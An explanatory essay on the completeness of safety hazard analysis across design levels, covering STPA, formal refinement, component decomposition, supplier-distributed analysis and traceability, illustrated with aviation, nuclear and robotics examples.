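# Whether a complete hazard analysis stays complete as a system is designed, built and trained

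## Losses, hazards, levels and three meanings of "complete"

In hazard analysis, safety engineers look for the conditions under which a system could cause harm, so that they can remove or control them beforehand. Makers of aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and medical devices all do this. They often begin when the system exists only as a brief description of what it should do, and the list of hazards can then be brief too. Sometimes they can argue convincingly that the list is complete, meaning that nobody can die in the ways under consideration unless the system first enters one of the few listed states.

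Engineers divide the system into components, write requirements for each, choose sensors and processors, and write code. In some systems they also train a neural network on data, in which case nobody writes down how that component works. Each step adds detail to the brief description that the people who listed the hazards did not have. Engineers disagree about whether the argument for completeness still holds after these additions, and the disagreement is hard to follow because "complete" can mean at least three things.

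### Losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas (2018) give usable definitions in their handbook for STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a top-down hazard analysis that treats safety as a control problem. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Their examples include death, injury, damage to the vehicle, a failed mission, leaked information and dissatisfied customers. The stakeholders choose the losses before the analysis begins, so any claim that the analysis is complete applies only to the losses they chose.

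A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the environment. In aviation, if the loss is loss of life, one hazard is an aircraft coming too close to another object. For aircraft in flight, this means violating the minimum separation standards. A hazard does not always lead to a loss, since two aircraft can pass much too close and both land safely.

Designers have more control over hazards than over losses. A release of radioactive material from a power plant may kill people if the wind carries it to a town. The plant's engineers control the release, but not the wind or, perhaps, the location of the town. Leveson and Thomas therefore recommend drawing the system boundary, the line between the system and its environment, around the parts over which the designers have some control. Hazards are states of the parts inside that boundary.

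Two further restrictions matter for completeness. A hazard must be a state that engineers want to prevent altogether. "Aircraft in flight" precedes every midair collision, but it isn't a hazard because preventing it would defeat the purpose of building aircraft. A hazard must also describe the system as a whole. Brake failure and hydraulic leaks are causes of hazards, and Leveson and Thomas keep them off the list because naming components so early makes it easy to overlook less obvious causes. Since "too close" mentions no component, replacing components cannot make it obsolete. The rule also keeps the list short, usually no more than seven to ten entries.

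People define these words differently. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, has used a simple example to argue that some standard engineering definitions of hazard and risk are deficient.

### Levels, refinement and decomposition

A level of abstraction is a description of the system in a fixed vocabulary of objects, properties and actions. *Ontological Hazard Analysis*, an overview of a method that grew out of Ladkin's work, treats each level as a formal language. Level 0 is a small language with names for objects and symbols for their properties and relations, and each lower level adds more of these to the one above. In a case study of a communications network for cars, the analysts started with three objects, ten properties and one relation. After three rounds, they had six objects, 45 properties and three relations.

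For air traffic, a Level 0 vocabulary might contain only aircraft, their positions and the relation "too close to". A lower level might add routes, altimeters, radio frequencies and controllers. An analyst can then write "the crew did not hear the instruction", a sentence that the Level 0 vocabulary cannot express.

Refinement means replacing a description with a more detailed one that is meant to satisfy it. For example, "Aircraft keep a safe distance" might become a rule giving distances in miles and feet. Decomposition means dividing a system-level requirement into requirements on separate components. For example, controllers issue instructions, crews follow them, an onboard device warns of nearby traffic, and route designers keep helicopters away from landing airliners. A refinement can leave the system undivided. When engineers decompose a requirement, they also have to show that the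 component requirements together satisfy the original.

Usage varies here too. *Application of a Safety-Driven Design Methodology to an Outer Planet Exploration Mission* (Owens, Herring and colleagues, 2008) describes each level as a complete view of the same system in its own language. Refinement and decomposition take place inside a level. The paper's example of a planetary lander still shows how the vocabulary changes between levels. The hazard is that the spacecraft touches the surface at more than 10 metres per second. The design level below it has a sensor that measures vertical velocity between −15 and 15 metres per second, and a "Landing Contingency Mode" that the spacecraft enters if the reading exceeds 10. An incorrectly calibrated sensor is now a possible cause of the hazard, which nobody could have listed before the design included a sensor.

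Moving between levels requires an abstraction mapping, a rule that determines which higher-level state a lower-level state counts as. *Ontological Hazard Analysis* writes these rules as "meaning postulates", which define the older terms in the newer vocabulary. The choice of rule can decide whether a hazard has occurred. On 4 August 2026 the presidential helicopter Marine One and a departing airliner came near each other north of Reagan National Airport in Washington. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, describes the event as a loss of separation. But by the preliminary estimate, the aircraft were 0.82 nautical miles apart sideways and 700 feet apart vertically at their closest, which meets the radar standard for that airspace of 1.5 nautical miles sideways or 500 feet vertically.

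A stricter safeguard had nevertheless failed. When the president is on board, the helicopter's crew has to call the tower three minutes before take-off, and the tower then stops all departures. The crew's calls did not get through. An analyst who defines "too close" as closer than the radar minimum would, on the preliminary figures, record no hazard that afternoon, while one who defines it as "airborne near a departure that the tower should have stopped" would record a hazard.

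### Three claims that "complete" can make

With these terms, the three claims are as follows.

- Hazard coverage: every path to a listed loss passes through at least one listed hazard.
- Cause coverage: the analysts have identified every way in which the system can enter a listed hazard.
- Requirement sufficiency: if all component requirements and stated assumptions hold, no listed hazard occurs.

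A behaviour is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that can be described in the vocabulary of a given level. In the sense of hazard coverage, a set of hazards H is complete at that level if every behaviour that ends in a listed loss contains at least one state sᵢ in H.

For collisions, "too close" passes this test because two aircraft that start apart and end in contact must pass through every distance in between, so at some moment they are closer than whatever minimum the analyst picked. The argument uses no facts about engines, pilots or software, so it holds however the aircraft is built. But the test is easy to pass. "Aircraft in flight" would also pass it for midair collisions, and is excluded only by the separate requirement that a hazard be worth preventing.

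The restriction to describable behaviours matters a great deal in this definition. Leveson and Thomas recount how two lithium-ion aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing battery smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the smoke could not be directed out of the cabin effectively. Suppose that such smoke killed a passenger. A vocabulary of aircraft and positions can describe the aircraft flying on, well separated from everything, but it cannot describe the death. The death is therefore not a counterexample to hazard coverage, and the hazard list would be complete at its own level even though it missed the death.

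The top-level vocabulary has no term for a blocked radio call either, but if the blocked call leads to a collision, the top-level description includes two aircraft converging, which the hazard "too close" covers. Added detail can therefore reveal either a new way into a listed state or a path to a loss that avoids every listed state. Only the second is a gap in hazard coverage. Coverage holds at a lower level if every lower-level behaviour that ends in a listed loss contains some state t for which α(t) is in H, where α is the abstraction mapping. The smoke-filled cabin fails this condition because α maps it to "aircraft at a safe distance", which is not in H.

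In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2016) accepts this relativity. He finds it odd that people call completeness impossible when analysis teams spend so much time discussing it. He advises teams to state an objective criterion, such as covering all hazards expressible in a listed vocabulary, and to show that the analysis meets it. He says they should then ask which phenomena the criterion leaves out and try to characterise them.

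Cause coverage is much harder to achieve than hazard coverage, as the midair collision over the Potomac River on 29 January 2025 illustrates. An Army helicopter and an airliner approaching Reagan National collided, and all 67 people on board died. Any two aircraft must come too close before they collide. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists causes that an engineer could not have derived from that fact alone, because they involve routes, radios and organisations. The helicopter route ran directly beneath an approach path for airliners, and controllers had a high workload. Helicopters and airplanes used separate radio frequencies, and blocked transmissions kept crucial instructions from coming through in full. Helicopters also routinely flew above their authorised altitudes in the area, and the Army's safety staff had not noticed.

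The same accident bears on requirement sufficiency. The airliner's collision-avoidance system worked as designed, but its altitude limits kept it from issuing its strongest alerts, which tell a crew how to manoeuvre, so close to the ground. That alone doesn't refute sufficiency, which concerns all the requirements together. The NTSB's finding about the helicopter routes is stronger evidence. Some helicopter operators believed that the published route altitudes separated them from airliners, but the NTSB found that no such separation existed. Following those altitudes perfectly would not have guaranteed a safe distance.

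None of the three claims follows from another. Suppose a rule keeps every helicopter off that stretch of river while an airliner is on approach. If everyone obeys it, no helicopter there can come too close to an arriving airliner, and one can show this without listing a single blocked call or misread chart. The rule would then be sufficient for this hazard without cause coverage, though judging whether everyone will obey it still requires the list of causes. A team could also know every route to a hazard and still write requirements that leave one of them open. And requirements that always keep aircraft apart don't protect the passenger in the smoke-filled cabin, so requirements can be sufficient for the listed hazards even when the list has a gap.

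### Two answers

*Ontological Analysis* (Ladkin, 2005) proposes a way to maintain these claims as the design becomes more detailed. It addresses what Ladkin calls the completeness question, which asks whether you have thought of everything and, if so, how you know. In his view, this question cannot be answered by common methods such as HAZOP, in which a team works through possible deviations from the intended design. He proposes starting with an extremely simple description of the system that is "close to obviously correct" and refining it in small, nearly trivial steps. Engineers then prove mathematically that each description refines the one above. If all the proofs hold, any remaining question of completeness concerns only the top description, where it is easiest to address.

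The method in *Ontological Hazard Analysis* still lets engineers add safety requirements at a lower level where they need them to guarantee the ones translated from above. Ladkin also concedes that a completeness question remains in his procedure, because someone has to list all the accidents and hazard events that the chosen language can express.

The other answer is that each design step needs a fresh hazard analysis. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly argue in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* that putting all the necessary information into the top requirement would work in theory but is impossible in practice, because later design decisions require detail that nobody can properly know until those decisions are made. They add that software can behave hazardously because of how engineers designed it, in ways that decomposing the requirements would not reveal.

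*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) turns this position into a procedure. At every tier of the design, engineers analyse the proposed design for hazardous failures that it could introduce, even if it implements all the safety requirements identified so far. If they discover hazards that were not apparent at the start, they must revise the hazard identification. On this view, a design step can undermine both requirement sufficiency and hazard coverage. Leveson and Thomas likewise treat the hazard list as open to revision, since later steps of the analysis may uncover new hazards.

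## How system hazards are divided among components

In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas work through an example about an airliner's wheel brakes in enough detail to show where an STPA analysis could become incomplete. It begins with the hazard that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground (H-4). The argument about midair collisions applies here too, because an aircraft cannot hit a terminal building without first being near it. At the levels below H-4, the analysis depends much more on what the analysts think of.

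### From one hazard to ten

To refine H-4, the analysts ask what someone has to control in order to prevent it. For an aircraft on the ground, Leveson and Thomas answer that this means deceleration, acceleration and steering. They then list ways in which each can go wrong, which gives ten sub-hazards:

- Deceleration: there is too little on landing, in a rejected take-off or while taxiing (H-4.1); it is uneven and swings the aircraft toward other objects (H-4.2); or it occurs after V1 during take-off (H-4.3).
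- Acceleration: there is too much while taxiing (H-4.4); it is uneven and swings the aircraft toward other objects (H-4.5); there is too little during take-off (H-4.6); it occurs during landing or while the aircraft is parked (H-4.7); or it continues during a rejected take-off (H-4.8).
- Steering: there is too little to follow the taxiway, runway or apron (H-4.9), or it takes the aircraft off them (H-4.10).

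V1 is the decision speed in a take-off. Above this speed the crew should normally continue, because there may not be enough runway left to stop.

No argument like the distance argument shows that these ten sub-hazards cover every way H-4 can occur. If a baggage truck drives into a parked aircraft, the aircraft has come too close to another object even though its deceleration, acceleration and steering were all correct. The list omits this case if the system is the airport, but not if the system is the aircraft, because the truck is then part of the environment. Leveson and Thomas don't claim that the list is exhaustive, and they treat this refinement as an optional step that helps to organise large analyses. But a team that organises its later work around the sub-hazards probably won't write a constraint for one that is missing.

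The analysts next turn each sub-hazard into a constraint by stating the opposite condition. The handbook derives three constraints this way from its deceleration sub-hazards. SC-6.1 requires deceleration within "TBD seconds" of a landing or rejected take-off, at a rate of at least "TBD m/s²", where TBD means "to be determined". SC-6.2 forbids uneven deceleration that causes a loss of directional control or takes the aircraft off the taxiway, runway or apron. SC-6.3 forbids deceleration after V1 during take-off.

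Leaving the numbers open is reasonable so early in a project, but nobody can show that SC-6.1 prevents H-4.1 until someone supplies them. Choosing the numbers will also introduce assumptions. For example, an engineer who derives the required rate from the length of a typical runway assumes that the aircraft will not land on a shorter one, but the finished constraint will include only the rate and not that assumption.

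### Responsibilities, beliefs and feedback

Leveson and Thomas draw a control structure to decide which part of the aircraft must do what. The diagram shows controllers and the processes they control, with commands running downward and feedback upward. They start with a few large blocks and add detail in stages. First they add subsystems that could enforce the constraints, such as wheel brakes and reverse thrust. Then they add a Brake System Control Unit (BSCU), which can brake automatically, to the wheel-braking subsystem. After assigning responsibilities, they divide the BSCU into an autobrake controller and a hydraulic controller.

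The eight responsibilities are as follows.

| | Who | Responsibility | Constraints served |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | Wheel brakes | Slow the wheels when the BSCU or crew commands it | SC-6.1 |
| R-2 | BSCU | Apply the brakes when the crew asks | SC-6.1 |
| R-3 | BSCU | Pulse the brakes in a skid | SC-6.2 |
| R-4 | BSCU | Brake automatically on landing or rejected take-off | SC-6.1 |
| R-5 | Crew | Decide when braking is needed | SC-6.1, SC-6.3 |
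| R-6 | Crew | Choose automatic, normal or manual braking | SC-6.1 |
| R-7 | Crew | Set up the BSCU and autobrake | SC-6.1 |
| R-8 | Crew | Monitor braking; on a malfunction, disable the BSCU and brake manually | SC-6.1, SC-6.2 |

A controller can carry out its responsibilities only if it has the right information. To carry out R-4, the BSCU needs to register that the aircraft has landed or that the crew has rejected the take-off. Leveson and Thomas call such internal information the controller's process model, or its "beliefs", a term they apply to software as well as people. They use these beliefs to work out what feedback the controller needs. Switches that detect weight on the wheels can indicate a landing, and the angle of the throttle lever can indicate a rejected take-off. To detect a skid for R-3, the BSCU needs wheel speeds and data from the inertial reference unit, which senses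 the aircraft's motion. The crew needs fault messages from the BSCU to carry out R-8.

This last step introduces an abstraction mapping, because "landed" describes an aircraft on a runway and "weight on wheels" describes the state of a switch. The two may not match if the wheels skim over water on the runway without spinning fast enough, or if a crosswind landing produces conflicting air and ground indications. A mismatch of this kind contributed to a landing accident at Warsaw in 1993.

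The eight responsibilities are not enough to enforce SC-6.3, the one of the three constraints that bans deceleration after V1. Only R-5 serves that constraint, and R-5 belongs to the crew. The BSCU can also apply the brakes by itself, and none of its responsibilities forbids this during a normal take-off. Every party could therefore carry out its listed responsibilities while the BSCU also braked after V1. In the terms introduced earlier, the eight lack requirement sufficiency. The handbook identifies this problem in the next step of the analysis.

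### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

In that step the analysts look for unsafe control actions. These are commands that, in a particular context and a worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds, which they illustrate with the autobrake:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires. The crew has armed the autobrake, but it does not brake after landing.
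- The controller gives a command that is unsafe in the context. The autobrake brakes during a normal take-off.
- The controller gives the command too early, too late or out of order. The autobrake starts too long after touchdown.
- The controller stops the command too soon or continues it for too long. The autobrake releases before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The handbook calls these categories "provably complete". It includes no proof, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. In any context, a controller either gives a command or doesn't. If it does, the problem can be the command itself, including its amount and direction, or its timing, meaning when it starts and how long it lasts.

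The list's history is a reason for some caution. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2013) reports that early applications of STPA did not include "applied too long". It was added in 2011, after his more systematic procedure found hazardous actions that analysts had missed. People had used an incomplete list until then without noticing, though this doesn't refute the claim about the present four.

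Even with a complete set of categories, the analyst also has to find the members of each. Three of the handbook's six examples fall in the second category: braking during take-off, braking too weakly after landing and braking unevenly after landing.

The analysts then convert each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller. "The autobrake brakes during a normal take-off" becomes "the autobrake must not brake during a normal take-off", which covers a case that R-1 to R-8 did not. Leveson and Thomas write such constraints even where the design has a safeguard, such as manual braking, because in the worst case the safeguard may fail too.

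In the final step of STPA, the analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or how a safe one could go wrong before it reaches the brakes. They now add sensors and actuators to the diagram, and one of the handbook's scenarios shows why this matters. A hydraulic valve fails and the brakes come on during take-off, although the BSCU sent no command. The BSCU has met its new constraint, and the wheel brakes have not violated R-1. R-1 requires them to slow the wheels on command but doesn't rule out braking without a command, so the design needs a further requirement.

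The other scenario involves two functions of the BSCU. While the anti-skid function pulses the brakes, the measured wheel speed may momentarily fall to zero even though the aircraft is still moving. The BSCU then treats the aircraft as stopped, and the autobrake does not brake. Anti-skid and autobrake each serve one of the constraints, but anti-skid can disable autobrake. Each time the model was expanded, the analysis found a hazardous scenario that the existing requirements did not prevent, as advocates of fresh analysis at each level would expect.

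### What an analyst can enumerate

Analysts can do some of this searching systematically. Thomas divides every hazardous control action into four parts: the controller, the command, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and the context. He describes the context by variables, each with a list of possible values, so k variables with n₁, n₂, …, nₖ values give n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ contexts. The analyst can list all of them in a table and decide for each whether it would be hazardous to give the command, or to give it too early or too late. A second table covers withholding the command.

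His introductory example is a controller for train doors. For the command to open the doors, the variables are whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency and whether the train is aligned with a platform. Each variable has two values, so there are eight contexts, which the table compresses into five rows because some variables make no difference in some cases. The table for withholding the command adds a fourth variable, whether a person is in the doorway, and covers the resulting sixteen contexts in six rows.

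The exercise reveals cases where the door controller may have no safe option. If there is a fire while the train is moving, opening the doors may injure passengers and keeping them shut may trap them. Thomas looks for a solution outside the door controller, such as giving passengers a way into the next car and having the brakes stop the train.

A larger example concerns the main steam line valve in a nuclear power plant with a pressurised water reactor. Radioactive coolant from the reactor heats separate water in a steam generator, and the steam drives a turbine. Closing the valve can isolate the steam generator if something leaks, but it also removes a normal means of cooling the reactor. The table has sixteen contexts, one for each combination of four yes-or-no variables: whether a tube in the steam generator has ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe leaks, whether the main steam line leaks,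 and whether other systems provide adequate cooling.

Closing the valve is hazardous in nine of the contexts and leaving it open is hazardous in fourteen. Both are hazardous in seven, all of which combine a leak or rupture with inadequate cooling from the other systems. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas concluded that earlier safety analyses may not have examined these seven for this valve. As a working assumption, the group would leave the valve open if only a steam generator tube had ruptured, accepting contamination to keep the cooling. It would close the valve in the other six. Existing controllers did not account for the other cooling systems and might close the valve on any rupture. This is good evidence that enumeration finds hazards that experienced people overlook, though it comes from one case study by the method's inventor.

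### What still rests on judgement

The enumeration covers every combination of the listed variables and values for each listed command, but people decide what goes on the lists. Thomas says that the method relies on the user to identify the relevant variables. He offers some help with a hierarchy of variables that starts from the wording of a hazard. For a proton therapy machine, the hazard is that the machine irradiates a prohibited area of the patient, so the first two variables are the area about to be irradiated and the prohibited areas. The irradiated area depends on the beam and on the patient's position, which in turn depends on the position of the table and of the patient on it. Every variable in the hierarchy has a reason to be there, but at each branch someone has to know what a quantity depends on. If an analyst doesn't know that the patient can shift on the table, using the hierarchy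 will not reveal it.

"Adequate" cooling is a two-valued summary of many temperatures, pressures and flows, so it is itself an abstraction mapping. If every detailed state of the plant maps to one of the sixteen contexts, the table remains exhaustive however much detail the engineers add. But a row's verdict remains correct only if every detailed state in that row deserves the same verdict. Thomas allows that the best action might depend on the type of tube rupture or on the pressure in the steam generator, in which case the analysis would need more detail. One row would then contain both states in which closing the valve is right and states in which it is wrong.

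Judging whether a context is hazardous takes expertise, and Thomas advises analysts to document the reasons for each judgment, including judgments that a context is not hazardous. Table size is also a practical limit, since twenty two-valued variables would make more than a million contexts. His thesis proposes algorithms and simplification techniques to handle this growth, but an analyst working by hand has a strong incentive to keep the list of variables short.

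Even the mechanical part of the analysis can contain errors. In the nuclear table for leaving the valve open, the ninth row repeats the context in the first row, where the pattern calls for the same context with inadequate cooling. In the braking example, Leveson and Thomas link braking during take-off to H-4.6 in one place and to H-4.5 in another, although H-4.5 concerns uneven acceleration. Software could find such errors easily. Thomas's slides, *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, list completeness and consistency checks among the advantages of formalising STPA. A program can check that a table contains every combination of the variables it is given, but it can't detect that the analysts overlooked a variable.

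Some dangers don't fit in these tables because they don't arise from commands. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure does not usually represent purely physical relations, such as the proximity of components or the spread of fire. If the hydraulic lines for normal and emergency braking run side by side, one burst tyre could cut both. An analyst who sees them only as two separate arrows on a diagram has no reason to suspect this, so someone also has to look at the physical layout.

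The handbook warns that later steps may uncover new hazards, and it gives a rule for catching them: every unsafe control action must trace to at least one hazard on the list. If the analysts find an action that seems dangerous but traces to no listed hazard, they may be missing a hazard and should consider adding or revising one. The rule depends on someone recognising a danger that the list gave them no reason to look for.

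### When component goals add up to the system goal

Even with no gaps in the lists, engineers still have to establish requirement sufficiency. Let G be the system goal, G₁ to Gₙ the goals of the components, and A the stated assumptions. Sufficiency is then the implication

G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ∧ A → G.

Here ∧ means "and". Some engineers combine STPA with Event-B, a formal modelling language, to prove implications of this kind.

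Suppose, using invented numbers, that SC-6.1 requires an aircraft to decelerate at 3 m/s² within two seconds of touchdown. Engineers divide this into 2 m/s² from the wheel brakes and 1 m/s² from reverse thrust, each within two seconds of the signal that the aircraft has landed. Both subsystems pass their tests. But if the signal arrives half a second after touchdown, full deceleration may begin half a second late, and the aircraft could then violate SC-6.1 even though both subsystems meet their requirements. The engineers left out the assumption that the signal arrives at the moment of touchdown. Neither supplier would discover this omission by testing its own subsystem against its own requirement.

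In *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems* (2009), Jennifer Black and Philip Koopman, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University, mathematically define two kinds of system goal. A goal is composable if goals for the components fully make it up, and emergent if they do not. Black and Koopman treat safety as emergent, which makes it hard to decompose, but they also identify special cases in which engineers can partly decompose an emergent goal. The component goals then help ensure safety, but part of it must still be handled at the system level.

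They find the component goals by indirect control path analysis, which Black and Koopman (2008) had proposed the year before in *Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies*. The analyst starts with a system safety goal and identifies the components that affect it, directly or through other components. In the braking example, a path would run from the aircraft's deceleration back through the wheel brakes and the hydraulic controller to the autobrake and its wheel-speed sensors. The analyst then writes subgoals along these paths, using a chosen strategy for covering the original goal. The paper applies the method to an elevator with distributed controllers and to a semi-autonomous car.

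For the later paper, Black and Koopman returned to a semi-autonomous automotive system and tested the result of the decomposition. They derived safety goals for the key subsystems, then monitored both the system goals and the subsystem goals while an implementation of the vehicle ran. The monitors may detect a violation at both levels, at neither, or at only one. If they detect one only at the subsystem level, the subgoal was stricter than the situation required, or another part of the system compensated. If they detect one only at the system level, the system goal failed although no subgoal violation was detected. Black and Koopman call this a false negative at the subsystem level.

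They found such false negatives and concluded that the subgoals did not fully compose the original safety goal. One genuine false negative is enough to refute the claim that meeting the subgoals guarantees meeting the safety goal, whereas no number of runs without one could prove it. The experiment tested only one set of subgoals on one vehicle, so it doesn't rule out better subgoals. The subsystem monitors did detect some of the system-level violations, and monitoring at both levels also revealed some safety-related errors that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The decomposition was therefore useful, but the engineers still needed to check the whole vehicle.

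Leveson and Thomas give conditions under which separate analyses of components can safely be combined. The components must operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the system. They must have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions between them, and examining their interactions in pairs must be enough. Leveson and Thomas think these conditions held well enough for older electromechanical systems but often fail where software connects the parts.

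One example is a test on a Navy aircraft. As instructed, the pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Aiming at a friendly aircraft is harmless if the dummy is fired, and substituting a missile may be useful against an enemy, but the combination was dangerous.

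*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two AI agents can together reach a forbidden capability even when neither can reach one alone. An agent here is a system described by the capabilities it can reach. Suppose one agent can reach capability a, the other can reach b, and any agent with both can reach the forbidden capability f. Both agents pass when checked separately, but the pair fails because together they can reach f.

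The effect depends on the new capability requiring both earlier ones. If every new capability required only one earlier capability, anything the pair could reach would lie at the end of a chain that starts with something one of the agents already had, and that agent could have followed the chain alone. Two safe agents would then remain safe together. Spera shows that the effect cannot arise in models that link capabilities only in pairs. The theorem establishes that separate checks are not enough in general, but someone must still examine the components together to determine whether a particular set contains such a combination.

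### When no one company can see the whole system

Looking at the components together may be impossible in practice. A carmaker buys subsystems from suppliers, who buy parts from other suppliers, and each company keeps some of its design secret. *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (Nouri, Berger and Törner, 2023) examines how this affects STPA. Nouri and Törner, of Volvo Cars, and Berger, of the University of Gothenburg, compared the existing guidelines and interviewed 14 car industry experts, who averaged 12 years of experience in safety.

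They identify five difficulties. The first is terminology. What STPA calls a system is roughly what ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls an item, so companies disagree about where the results of STPA belong in their processes. The other four concern who knows what:

- STPA has no modular form that hides the inside of a subsystem. Twelve of the 14 experts confirmed that carmakers and suppliers do not have full technical transparency toward each other, and 11 said that a supplier's analysis should include only the subsystem for which it is responsible.
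- A subsystem supplier can't identify the vehicle's hazards. Twelve experts confirmed that it does not receive the definition of the whole vehicle function, and eight said that suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios.
- A supplier can't draw the whole control structure, since it has only the information relevant to its own part, as 11 experts confirmed.
- There are no systematic links between the carmaker's analysis and the supplier's.

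The last difficulty comes from how the handbook handles detail. In the braking example, the analysts replace the BSCU with its internal controllers. This works well if one team can see everything, but it ends in a single large diagram that shows the inside of every component. Nouri and colleagues say that ISO 26262 needs at least three levels of safety analysis to match its hierarchy of requirements, and that autonomous driving may need more than five. Some industry guidance avoids the problem by recommending older methods, such as fault trees, for the lower levels. The carmaker and its suppliers would then have no systematic way to connect their results.

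Their remedy is an adaptation called Sub-STPA. At the top level, the carmaker treats the automated driving system as a closed box, identifies the hazards and unsafe control actions, and writes safety requirements. A supplier at a lower level starts from the requirements passed down to it instead of identifying hazards, and links its work to those requirements. Its control structure models only its own elements and treats everything outside them as a single controlled process that provides inputs and receives outputs. The supplier then looks for unsafe control actions and their causes in the usual way.

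For a camera-based system that detects objects, this reduces the diagram from eight elements to two. Nouri and colleagues estimate that the full version would take about four times the effort. They also argue that the full version may be less accurate, because a camera supplier would have to guess how the carmaker combines camera data with data from other sensors.

The interviewers showed the experts both approaches without saying which was new and asked which they would recommend to such a supplier. Eleven of the 14 chose Sub-STPA. That supports the diagnosis and suggests that suppliers would find Sub-STPA easier to use. But the experts judged a hypothetical example, and nobody counted the dangers that each approach finds or misses. The paper leaves a detailed case study to future work.

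Under Sub-STPA, a supplier's analysis can at best be complete relative to the requirements it received. If the carmaker left out a requirement, the supplier can't notice the omission because it has no list of vehicle hazards to check against. If two suppliers' subsystems are dangerous only in combination, each supplier sees the other's subsystem as part of the surrounding process. The carmaker then has to find the dangerous combination, although it may not know how either subsystem works internally.

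## Trace links and intent specifications

A carmaker that cannot see inside a supplier's camera can still ask which requirement each part serves, and engineers record the answers as trace links. The simplest trace link is a pair of identifiers with a direction, such as "this requirement comes from that hazard" or "this code implements that requirement". NASA's software engineering handbook calls for links in both directions, so that a team can go from any requirement to its design, code and tests, and back.

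### From a hazard to a code file and back

*Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) gives an example from DroneResponse, a system of drones for search and rescue. One hazard is that a drone enters restricted airspace, where it could cause an accident with, say, a medical flight. A fault tree traces this hazard back to the events that could cause it. One event at the bottom of the tree is the drone using stale data about restricted airspace.

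A link leads from this event to requirement UAV-1387, under which a drone in autonomous mode must fetch restricted-airspace data from LAANC, an American airspace service for drones. Further links lead to a design definition, under which the drone checks the data continuously, and to the file MonitorAirspace.java. The links stop at the file, so a developer has to read the code to find the exact line. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also built a prototype plug-in for tracing from the code back to the fault tree. It displays what a piece of code contributes to the tree and prompts anyone who changes the code to justify the change.

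In a later version, the developers replaced the continuous check with one that uses fewer resources and runs only when the drone plans a new flight path. The new design and its file, OnDemandAirspace.java, link to the same requirement and the same fault, so the chain has no gap. The new design also satisfies the requirement as written, because UAV-1387 doesn't specify how often the drone must fetch the data. But if the authorities close an area for a medical helicopter ten minutes after a drone has planned its path, the drone may fly in on stale data, which is the fault the requirement was meant to prevent. The old design could pick up the closure at its next check.

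UAV-1387 was therefore too weak from the start, and the first design hid this by doing more than the requirement specified. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang rely on a safety analyst to judge whether the change is safe. Their tool highlights the change and passes a warning along the links to the fault tree and the safety case, so the analyst at least knows where to look.

### Seven levels and the reasons between them

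A bare link records that two items are connected, but not why. Intent specifications, which Nancy Leveson developed, add the reason. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of her book *Engineering a Safer World*, she explains that they contain nothing that a detailed specification would not normally include. The difference is in how they organise it:

| Level | Contents | What people use it to reason about |
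|---|---|---|
| 0. Management | Project plans, safety plan, status | Whether the work is following the plan |
| 1. System purpose | Goals, hazards, safety constraints, assumptions, known limitations | What to build, and the trade-offs between goals |
| 2. Design principles | Physical and engineering principles behind the design | How the design will meet the goals and constraints |
| 3. Architecture | Models of each component's inputs and outputs | How the components behave together, whatever is inside them |
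| 4. Design representation | Detailed hardware and software designs | How to design a single component |
| 5. Physical representation | Code, assembly instructions | How to build it |
| 6. Operations | Manuals, audit procedures, error reports | Whether the system in use still matches the designers' assumptions |

Each level supplies the goals for the one below, so engineers can follow a link up from an item to see why it is there, or down to see how it is achieved. Owens and colleagues also link items on the same level, for instance a hazard to the safety constraint they derived from it. Engineers don't have to write the levels in order, and they usually work on several at once.

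Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist (2010), in *Semantic Decoupling*, point out that these links rest on the designers' reasons rather than on mathematical relations, and that one lower item may serve several purposes. Intent specifications therefore differ from Ladkin's approach, in which engineers prove each step from one level down to the next. Leveson expects expert review, rather than automated tools or formal proofs, to find most of the safety-related errors in specifications, though she gives no figures for this.

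*An Intent Specifications Model for a Robotic Software Control System*, by Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson, specifies MAPS, the software that moves and positions the Tessellator robot, at levels 1 to 3. Tessellator was meant to inspect the roughly 17,000 heat-resistant tiles on the underside of the Space Shuttle and take over the job of injecting each one with a toxic waterproofing chemical after every flight. The robot becomes unstable when it extends its arm, so it has stabiliser legs, which it must retract before driving.

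At level 1, hazard H3 is that the robot's base becomes unstable. Two safety constraints follow from it: the arm must move only when the legs are deployed (SC7), and the legs must not retract until the arm is fully stowed (SC8). At level 2, the 2010 version has MAPS switch off the wheel motors before it deploys the legs. The recorded reason is that an accidental command could otherwise set the robot moving with its legs out. An engineer who later wants to save time by leaving the motors on can look up this reason and see the risk.

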